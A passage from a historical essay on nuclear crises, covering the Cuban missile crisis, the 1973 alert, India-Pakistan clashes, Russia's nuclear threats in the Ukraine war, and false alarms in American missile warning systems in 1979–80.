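Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as the ExComm, and secretly taped many of their discussions. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that day that they would rather do nothing than bomb only the missiles; they wanted a much larger attack.

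*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains a transcript of the 19 October meeting at which the Chiefs made their case. General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, said that a blockade would lead to war. He thought Moscow would not retaliate against West Berlin as long as Washington made clear that it would fight. Kennedy did not believe that Soviet leaders would let him destroy their missiles and "kill a lot of Russians" without responding. He expected them to take Berlin by force, which would leave him only one option, "to fire nuclear weapons—which is a hell of an alternative". He said that without Berlin and the European allies to think about, "our answer would be quite easy".

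This is among the most direct evidence of nuclear restraint, though Kennedy's reasoning was indirect. In this argument, he worried less that the Soviets would answer the bombing with a nuclear strike than that he would have to start a nuclear war himself to keep the American commitment to Berlin. A commitment made to restrain the Soviet Union was therefore restraining the United States.

The National Security Council (1962) minutes of 20 October set out the main options:

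| Option | Supporters | Argument for | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise air strike | The Joint Chiefs; McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser | The Soviet troops would soon hide the missiles, so this was the last chance to destroy them | It would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best and kill several thousand Russians |
| Blockade, then an air strike if the missiles stayed | CIA director John McCone, who wanted a 72-hour limit; Robert Kennedy, the attorney general | It would give Moscow time to react and avoid comparisons with Pearl Harbor | An ultimatum was too risky |
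| Blockade, then negotiation | Robert McNamara, the defence secretary; Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN | It would avoid a sudden move that could escalate to general war | It was slow, and some fifty missiles could be ready by mid-December |

The advisers had the same intelligence but judged the risk very differently. Sixteen missiles could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. When asked whether the United States dared attack them, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that leaving them in place was riskier. He also did not share McNamara's fear that American use of nuclear weapons in Cuba would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States.

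McCone admitted that nobody knew whether warheads had reached Cuba. They had been there since 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Soviet forces might also have used short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion. A Soviet draft order of 8 September would have allowed the commander in Cuba, Issa Pliyev, to use them against a landing, but nobody signed or sent it. Radchenko thinks Pliyev probably never had that authority, and the incomplete evidence suggests that on 22 October Moscow forbade any nuclear use.

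Kennedy chose the blockade but told the military to have an air strike ready within three days, so he had postponed the attack without ruling it out. Besides nuclear war, he worried about how the allies would react, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, argued that a surprise attack could not be justified legally or morally. McNamara said many years later that Kennedy had mainly feared a conventional war with the Soviet Union. Lebow and Stein report that other members of the ExComm disagreed, and what Kennedy told the Chiefs on 19 October supports them.

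### How the two leaders settled

On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine, and American forces went to DEFCON 3. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 two days later. By the morning of 25 October Khrushchev had concluded that he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without a war.

Downes and Glaser find that news of DEFCON 2 reached Moscow too late to affect this decision. Khrushchev thought the Americans were about to invade Cuba and that a conventional war there would inevitably turn nuclear. But the alert may have influenced his terms. After hearing of it, he offered to remove the missiles in return for only a promise not to invade. When no attack came, he sent a second letter that also asked for the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. So if Cuba was a success for nuclear compellence, the visible preparations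 for a conventional invasion deserve more of the credit than the nuclear alert.

McNamara told Kennedy on 20 October that the United States could get the missiles out of Cuba only by offering something in return. Kennedy agreed to give up the missiles in Turkey and Italy if the Russians raised the matter. On 27 October his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, provided Moscow kept the deal secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade.

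Lebow and Stein take these terms as evidence that fear of war mattered more than the size of the arsenals, because the side with ten times as many weapons still made concessions. Bundy later explained that if a single Soviet weapon had hit an American target, "we would all be losers". But Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he received the offer on Turkey, so the trade explains the final terms better than it explains his retreat. He also faced a conventional war near Florida that he was bound to lose, and fear of that defeat is hard to separate from fear of nuclear war.

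There is little sign that Khrushchev ever considered striking first. He was horrified when Castro hinted at a nuclear attack on the United States, and Radchenko finds no surviving Soviet evidence that Moscow intended to authorise one from Cuba.

### The submarine B-59 and other things the leaders did not control

On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Moscow, killing the pilot. An article in The Big Issue lists this among the reasons Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The same day another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* reports that the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles.

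Also on 27 October, American warships trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* is the best-known account. Orlov, who led the submarine's signals intelligence team, remembered men fainting in temperatures of 45 to 50°C. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After an especially strong explosion, he shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. He then calmed down, consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

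Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, is now famous as the man who saved the world, but his only known public statement on the incident, from 1997, does not discuss using the nuclear torpedo or mention any part he played himself. In the statement, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, he said the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire left Savitsky, the captain, blinded and shocked. He said Savitsky could have dived and gone to war, believing he was under attack.

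That part of the story comes from others, including Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. He said that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the way down. According to Ketov, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. In this version the order never reached the torpedo officer, whereas in Orlov's the captain gave it to him directly. Two more officers from B-59 recalled an order to prepare the torpedo. According to Peace News, the historian Serhii Plokhy reads both accounts as placing the order before the submarine surfaced. If everyone's memory is right, Savitsky may have twice come close to using the torpedo.

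Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts and found many contradictions. He concludes that no single person deserves to be called the man who saved the world and that the peaceful ending was not due to good luck. Radchenko endorses another historian's judgement that the chance of nuclear war starting this way was "exceedingly small". Yet Ketov and Orlov both describe an exhausted captain who thought that war had begun, or might have, and called for a nuclear weapon before colleagues helped to calm him. Their accounts make it hard to be sure that the risk was tiny. A launch would have been nuclear use, but it would have led to an exchange only if Kennedy had decided to respond with nuclear weapons.

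The hunt for submarines was part of the blockade, which McNamara had recommended as the option least likely to escalate. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at "between one out of three and even" (quoted in Saradzhyan, 2021, *Plokhy’s New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*). He could not have calculated such a figure, but it shows how dangerous he thought the crisis had been.

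### Did nuclear threats cause the crisis or end it?

Lebow and Stein argue that nuclear threats did more to cause the crisis than to end it. They distinguish between the strategy of deterrence and its reality. The strategy consists of the build-ups, deployments and threats that governments use to influence one another. The reality is that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both sides, whoever has more weapons. They argue that the strategy brought on the crisis and the reality ended it. They think a limited arsenal and a shared fear of war would have been enough to deter.

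The distinction is useful, but it does not hold for the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev gave way because visible American preparations led him to expect an invasion. Those preparations were as much a part of the strategy as the Jupiter missiles had been. Threats helped to end the crisis as well as to start it, and much of their force came from the fear of nuclear war.

Lebow and Stein also tested their argument on the Cold War as a whole. They asked scholars and former officials to rank Soviet challenges to the West by gravity, and compared the rankings with the nuclear balance. The most serious challenges came in 1948–52 and 1959–62, when the United States was clearly ahead. The Soviet Union was restrained from about 1982 to 1985, when some Americans believed it had the advantage. Lebow and Stein conclude that Soviet leaders took risks when they felt weak and desperate. This is good evidence against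 the idea that American superiority kept the Soviet Union quiet, but weaker evidence that superiority provoked the challenges, because the American lead also grew during the calmer years between the two periods.

### The alert of October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which many governments already believed had nuclear weapons. By 24 October Israeli forces had encircled Egypt's Third Army, and a ceasefire arranged by Washington and Moscow was failing. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet troops to Egypt together and said he might act alone if the United States refused. That night the United States raised its forces' alert level to DEFCON 3. Soviet troops did not go to Egypt, and the crisis soon passed.

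Lebow and Stein found that Brezhnev had already decided against sending troops when the American alert began. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, feared that its soldiers would run into the advancing Israelis and that the fighting would spread. It did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over Egypt, and the alert left Brezhnev and some of his colleagues angry and humiliated. From Washington, the outcome looked like successful deterrence. Henry Kissinger had warned the Soviet ambassador on 12 October, before the alert, that American forces would meet any intervention, and an American official, Peter Rodman, later called unilateral Soviet intervention "absolutely impermissible".

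So fear of war restrained Moscow, and the American alert was probably unnecessary, although Kissinger could not have known that. Soviet leaders feared any war with the United States, and Lebow and Stein found no evidence that they worked out how a clash in Egypt might become nuclear. The alert could also have made matters worse. American leaders were confident that it carried no risk when they ordered it, but they did not fully understand what DEFCON 3 would mean for the forces involved.

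Brezhnev's own threat backfired too. He wanted Washington to restrain Israel, and Kissinger treated the message as a challenge to American resolve.

### Iraq's chemical weapons in 1991

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but the Gulf War often appears in arguments about deterrence because Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein, warning of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation, but his secretary of state, James Baker, wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that a chemical attack could bring it.

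Downes and Glaser classify the episode as one without a nuclear threat. Some Iraqi officials later said that fear of a nuclear reply had held them back, but Iraq had other reasons for caution. Coalition troops had protective equipment, and Washington had hinted that it would overthrow Saddam's government if he used such weapons. The case for Bush's warning is weaker still because Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells, although the same letter had threatened the same "terrible price" for doing so. The warning therefore deterred at most some of the acts it covered.

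### India and Pakistan since 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were fighting each other a year later. Pakistani soldiers had occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India drove them back between May and July 1999. Pakistani officials hinted at nuclear use, which Downes and Glaser classify as deterrence. India's government ordered its air force not to cross the line, even though this made the fighting harder. It also had political reasons for restraint. Staying on its own side helped win American support, and President Bill Clinton pressed Pakistan to withdraw. Bruce Riedel, one of Clinton's aides, wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal, but Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, wrote that its nuclear weapons were not yet operational.

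India did not attack Pakistan in the stand-off of 2001–02, but it did in February 2019. After a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, well inside Pakistan. Pakistan launched air strikes in response the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. It also called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Two days later it released the pilot, and the fighting died down. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, claimed in his memoirs that the two countries had come close to nuclear war. He based this on an Indian minister's belief that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons, and he credited American diplomacy with calming both sides.

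The fighting of May 2025 was heavier. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as militant bases, and Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. The two sides attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery for the next three days. On 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and Pakistan attacked Indian military sites. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then denied that one was taking place.

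The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon, and President Donald Trump was the first to announce it. He has since said that he prevented a nuclear war by threatening to cut off trade. India's government says that Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, that the two agreed to stop, and that trade never came up. Pakistan credited Trump and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir and Pakistan has long wanted it, so each government's account suits its own position. None of these accounts establishes that fear of nuclear war led either side to stop.

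Across the three conflicts, Indian attacks reached further into Pakistan despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which fits the stability-instability paradox. Both governments kept the fighting short and did not send large armies across the border. Nuclear deterrence would predict this restraint, but cost and foreign pressure could also explain it. The strike on Nur Khan was especially risky because Pakistani commanders could have mistaken it for the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces.

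### What documents can establish

American officials' accounts of the Cuban missile crisis proved as unreliable as their accounts of Korea and Iran. For years, Americans described the crisis as a plain victory because Kennedy had kept secret his deal to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Some officials from his administration said he had decided before the crisis to remove the missiles. A reader who trusted them would have concluded that Khrushchev retreated only because Kennedy stood firm.

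Documents from the time are better evidence, but many are missing. The American military apparently destroyed the transcripts of the Joint Chiefs' meetings during the Cuban crisis, leaving only notes taken in 1976. The Russian defence ministry declassified files on the Cuban deployment in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center, but documents on the submarines' mission remain closed. Even a tape can be misleading, since Kennedy knew he was recording the Chiefs on 19 October and was trying to persuade them. His remarks about Berlin are still strong evidence of his reasons, because he acted on them the next day.

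General deterrence is even harder to document, because a government that planned no attack out of fear leaves the same records as one that never wanted to attack. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States might have been able to destroy the Soviet Union in a first strike and suffer relatively little damage. Lebow and Stein say that American leaders never considered such a war, and they see no reason to think that Soviet leaders were more eager to start one. They attribute the long peace partly to fear and partly to both governments' relative contentment, which Mueller also credits.

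## Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine

Russia has issued well over a hundred nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Stulberg's *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (2026). Most were public, as were many of the Western decisions Moscow hoped to influence. Researchers can therefore establish who threatened what and when without relying on memoirs, but the Kremlin's deliberations remain secret.

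If Russia's nuclear threats kept NATO out of the fighting, that would be deterrence, while getting Western governments to stop arming Ukraine would be compellence because the deliveries had already begun. Another question is whether foreign warnings kept Russia from using a nuclear weapon. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a Russian nuclear strike on it would lead to an exchange only if another nuclear-armed state responded with nuclear weapons.

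### From the invasion to the new doctrine

President Vladimir Putin made the first threat on 24 February 2022, in the speech announcing the invasion. He warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "never seen" in their history. The historian Minic (2025), in *Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, matches later signals to the events that preceded them. These are some of the main ones:

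| Date | What had just happened | Russian signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2022 | Western governments decided to cut off several Russian banks from the SWIFT payment network and freeze Russian assets | Putin puts nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime" | Sanctions and arms deliveries continued |
| 21 September 2022 | Russian forces suffered setbacks around Kharkiv and Kherson | Putin threatens to use every weapon Russia has to protect its territory | Ukraine kept advancing |
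| February–March 2023 | Western governments agreed to send tanks | Putin suspends New START, which limited US and Russian strategic weapons, and says tactical nuclear weapons will go to Belarus | The tanks arrived |
| November 2023 | Washington approved F-16 fighters and sent ATACMS missiles | Russia withdraws its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | Ukraine received both weapons |
| February–May 2024 | President Emmanuel Macron of France would not rule out sending troops | Putin issues two warnings, and Russia holds its first official tactical nuclear exercises since the Soviet collapse | No Western combat troops went |
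| 19–21 November 2024 | Washington let Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia | Russia publishes a new nuclear doctrine and fires an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable missile, without a nuclear warhead | The strikes continued |

Russia's nuclear doctrine was the most formal of these signals. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which is how Moscow describes the war in Ukraine. Some Western analysts called the revision insignificant. Minic disagrees, partly because the revision brought back ideas from the 1990s, when Russia also considered its conventional forces weak.

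### NATO stayed out

Putin's first warning can't explain the American decision not to fight, because the United States had already said it would not intervene. Russia's nuclear weapons may still have shaped that decision. The Estonian think tank ICDS recalls in *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026) that early in the war President Joe Biden described avoiding a third world war as the central aim of American policy. His words are good evidence that the danger of escalation influenced him, but weaker evidence that Putin's threats did, since a president who feared nuclear war with Russia would have feared it without them.

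It is also unclear whether Russia's nuclear threats kept Western combat troops out of Ukraine in 2024. Putin threatened Macron, and no combat troops went, but Germany and other allies had rejected the idea before he made the threat.

Russia was also careful to avoid a direct war with NATO. In the first three and a half years of the war, it did not bomb Poland, the main route for Western arms, or the NATO intelligence systems that help Ukraine attack Russian territory, although some Russian military writers urged conventional strikes on those systems. In September 2025 it sent about twenty drones towards Poland, which Minic considers a deliberate warning. Fear of NATO's response is the obvious explanation, though this is inferred from Russia's behaviour.

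### Weapons came late, but they came

Most analysts think the threats slowed Western aid but didn't stop it. Baev (2024) judged that Putin's warnings had some effect but far less than he had expected, and Minic reached a similar conclusion. In November 2026, Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn wrote in the Polish magazine Nowa Europa Wschodnia that fear of escalation was still limiting Western military aid.

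The reasons for the delays in delivering weapons are hard to establish. Besides any fear of Russian escalation, governments had small stocks, crews to train and allies to consult. The limits on how Ukraine could use the weapons are better evidence of that fear. Ukraine first fired American ATACMS missiles in October 2023, but the United States did not let it fire them into Russia until November 2024. A shortage of missiles could explain why Washington sent only a few, but it explains less well why Ukraine could not fire them into Russia.

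Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, concludes that nuclear weapons were not an effective instrument of coercion. He is right if the test is whether Russia isolated Ukraine. But thirteen months is a long time in a war, and the threats helped Moscow if they caused even part of that delay. They also had drawbacks for Russia. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) links them and Russia's nuclear modernisation to higher Western defence spending and to decisions by France, Britain and the United States to enlarge their arsenals.

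ICDS explains the declining effect with Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Putin's early threats were vague, so Western governments could not rule out that he would lose control of events. After he repeated them many times without acting, they began to look like calculated pressure. Putin also contradicted himself. He said in October 2022 that using nuclear weapons would be useless, and in October 2023 that he saw no need to change the doctrine, which he changed a year later. Russian military theorists had advised that a head of state should take part in nuclear threats only indirectly.

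Western governments could learn about Russia's willingness to use nuclear weapons by crossing its "red lines". Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that Russia is willing to use nuclear weapons over Western aid, and that a willing Russia would have a 20% chance of doing so each time someone crosses a red line. After eight crossings without nuclear use, the government should lower its estimate from 30% to about 7%.

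That figure is too reassuring because it treats every red line as equally dangerous. Western governments took the steps they considered safest first. They sent tanks before fighter jets, and jets before they permitted long-range strikes. Russia's restraint after the early steps is therefore weaker evidence of how it would respond to the next one. According to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of academics, many of the announced lines were only tools of pressure, and the West had probably not crossed the real ones.

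### Why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv, and the Russian army around Kherson was in danger of being cut off. On 21 September Putin promised to defend Russian territory with every available weapon. On 30 September Russia annexed four Ukrainian regions that it only partly controlled, which seemed to extend the nuclear threat to land that Ukraine was retaking. The next day Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, called for the use of a low-yield nuclear weapon.

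Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that the White House came to put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50%. The New York Times reported in November 2022 that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how Moscow might use a tactical nuclear weapon. Its sources said that Putin had not taken part and that American officials had seen no sign that Russia was moving warheads into place. Some of the public alarm was less well founded. In their podcast *Another Crazy Train*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2022) dismissed reports of a nuclear convoy heading for Ukraine.

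Minic is certain that Russia never intended to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. He points out that Russia skipped the preparatory steps described in its own military theory, such as moving warheads from central depots to bases. Podvig says only that nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it considered using them. Podvig's caution seems better founded, because a government can consider a strike long before it moves any warheads.

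American officials warned Russia publicly and privately. In September the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said on television that any nuclear use would bring "catastrophic consequences" for Russia. In a call on 21 October, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, that nuclear use would make Washington reconsider "all the restraints that we have been operating under", according to *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026), a blog post that takes its title from the call. That month General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the Russian chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, what would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Gerasimov named a threat to the regime, an attack with weapons of mass destruction and "catastrophic battlefield losses". Milley assured him that none of these would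 happen. Minic suspects that Gerasimov exaggerated to discourage Ukraine and its suppliers, since Russia had the reserves to recover from a lost battle.

Six days after Austin's call, Putin said publicly that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons. Russian officials had already issued similar denials in May and August, so the timing is only weak evidence that the warning worked.

Podvig puts more weight on pressure from many governments. The UN General Assembly voted in March to deplore Russia's decision to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces. In August, at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russian diplomats had to insist that Russia would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was at stake. India's defence minister told Shoigu on 26 October that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. On 4 November, President Xi Jinping of China publicly opposed using them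 or threatening to use them. Later that month the G20, which includes Russia, declared at its summit in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible".

These statements show broad opposition to nuclear use, even among countries that had not joined Western sanctions, and are consistent with Tannenwald's nuclear taboo. Podvig also has evidence that the pressure changed what Russia said. The Russian government issued a formal statement that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation". Any effect on what Russia would have done can only be inferred. The Financial Times reported in July 2023 that Xi had warned Putin against nuclear use, but they met in March 2023, too late to explain Russia's behavior the previous autumn.

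Podvig thinks the doctrine made the threat harder to believe. Russia had to argue that losing the annexed regions would endanger the state, but hardly any country recognised them as Russian, and Russia could have ended the danger by withdrawing. The claim was tested in November 2022, when Russian troops left Kherson, the only regional capital they had captured in the war, six weeks after Moscow had declared it part of Russia. But the troops withdrew in good order across the Dnieper, so Russia never faced the collapse that American officials feared most. The officials' warnings may have been unnecessary, or the most dangerous moment may not have arrived.

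### Ukraine attacked Russia itself

In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Unlike Kherson, Kursk is internationally recognised as Russian territory, and Ukraine still occupied part of it when Russia adopted the new doctrine on "territorial integrity". Russia fought back with conventional forces, including North Korean troops. Its nuclear arsenal had not deterred a non-nuclear state from invading, although Ukraine was already fighting for survival and had less to lose than a government at peace.

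On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases that housed strategic bombers. Russian doctrine allows nuclear use in response to an attack that undermines the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Kremlin warned the Trump administration of a "nuclear confrontation", and American officials distanced themselves from the operation, but Russia again responded with conventional weapons. Minic estimates that Ukraine has damaged or destroyed 10–20% of Russia's strategic and long-range bombers over the whole war.

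That left Russia with its submarines and land-based missiles, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate. But Stulberg argues that in a long campaign, repeated small attacks could persuade them that their nuclear forces are steadily becoming more vulnerable, and that a preventive nuclear attack on Ukraine is worth the risk. The danger of pre-emption could therefore grow slowly, even though Russia has not responded to any attack so far with nuclear weapons.

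### Whether ignored threats lead to larger ones

In July 2022 General Nogin, the deputy head of the academy that trains Russia's missile officers, recommended a sudden demonstration of nuclear capability modelled on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A colonel at the same academy later proposed a "demonstrative use" of nuclear weapons against enemy forces. They published these ideas in Russian military journals, so some officers clearly wanted stronger measures because the threats were failing. Starchak (2024) and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* trace Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine to warnings that the West had ignored.

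But Russia has adopted the milder proposals. The Oreshnik missile it fired in November 2024 carried no nuclear warhead, and Moscow notified the United States thirty minutes before the launch. In December 2025 Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, confirmed that Russia had deployed the Oreshnik in his country. *Moscow's Coercive Nuclear Threats*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, interprets this as a signal to the West during peace negotiations. In 2025 Minic thought nuclear use very unlikely and expected bolder conventional provocations instead.

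New START expired in February 2026, and Russian warnings became more frequent again in the autumn. On 1 October Putin said the world was living through a dangerous moment and that nobody must ever use weapons of mass destruction, according to Reuters' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argues that he doesn't want a nuclear war and is raising the threat to bully others.

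On 21 November a Ukrainian drone hit the Russian cargo ship *Sparta II* in the Gulf of Finland. Two days later Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, published an article claiming that Russia had a right, and sometimes a duty, to use nuclear weapons. He added that situations in which Russia's nuclear doctrine permits their use had already arisen, but Moscow had seen no direct need for it. On 26 November Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, accused NATO of preparing to seize Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. He called this a rehearsal of "a direct path to nuclear war", as Lemon reported in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* (2026).

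The day before, Jared Kushner, an American peace envoy, had said that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" in Ukraine. Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown ‘restraint’ in Ukraine* (2026) also covered the remark. News reports gave neither the date nor the form of the promise. Putin could break it with few consequences, so it is weak evidence of what he would do if his army were collapsing. Medvedev's admission is more informative, because it shows that Russia does not treat its written conditions for nuclear use as automatic triggers.

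## False alarms and misread exercises

A nuclear war could start without a deliberate threat if a government wrongly concluded that missiles were on their way. The superpowers built warning systems to protect their ability to retaliate, and false alarms began almost at once. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and signaled a missile attack.

### From a warning to a launch order

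The American warning system is the best documented, largely because of a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated them, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes the system. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars then track the missiles. Because the two sensors measure different things, whatever fools a satellite should not fool a radar.

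Most of the data went first to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to three other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The satellites and the main radars that watched for submarine missiles also reported to all four posts directly. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers could hold up to three kinds of conference call:

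| Conference | Who joins | What they decide | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Whether the data show a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What the threat is, and how to protect the forces | 4 |
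| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | How to respond | None, then or earlier |

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take much less. Officers need some of that time to check the warning and transmit an order. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule that *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces to a 1948 policy paper.

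The president could ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survived, above all the submarines, or launch on warning, firing the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroyed them. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be called back if the warning turns out to be false. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Robert McNamara once told an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defence secretary, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

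By the late 1970s the American war plan included the option of launching on warning. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported it because it made an attack on American missile silos less attractive to Moscow. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". The Reagan administration decided not to rely on launching on warning, but it wanted Soviet planners to think that it might.

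War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues against keeping the option to fire before incoming warheads land. If the attack is real, the United States will retaliate anyway, so the option makes a decision to retaliate more likely only when the alarm is false. The argument holds only if somebody could still give the order after the warheads landed, which Odom doubted in 1980. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to seek a presidential directive that would speed up work on a command system that could survive a large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing, not in the five or ten minutes" that NORAD could give the president.

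The Soviet Union addressed the same problem with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. This left the decision to very few people, but it also gave Soviet leaders less reason to act on a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

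### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command post brought Odom into a threat assessment conference. One of three West Coast radars had indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system, and Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that he had to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer should technically have called Brown and Brzezinski, but he held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

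The alarm of 9 November was far larger. A simulated Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test its computers appeared on live warning displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. In a secret report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. Officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

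Accounts differ on how far the alert went. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter in a secret message that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. He was defending his own department, but Carter could have checked the claim.

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's national security staff. As quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Gates writes that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blames an exercise tape, which would make this the November 1979 alarm. But the hour and the numbers fit the alarm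 of 3 June 1980 better, and Gates, who was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, may have merged the two.

That alarm began at 2:26 a.m., when SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which saw no missiles, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed changing numbers, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

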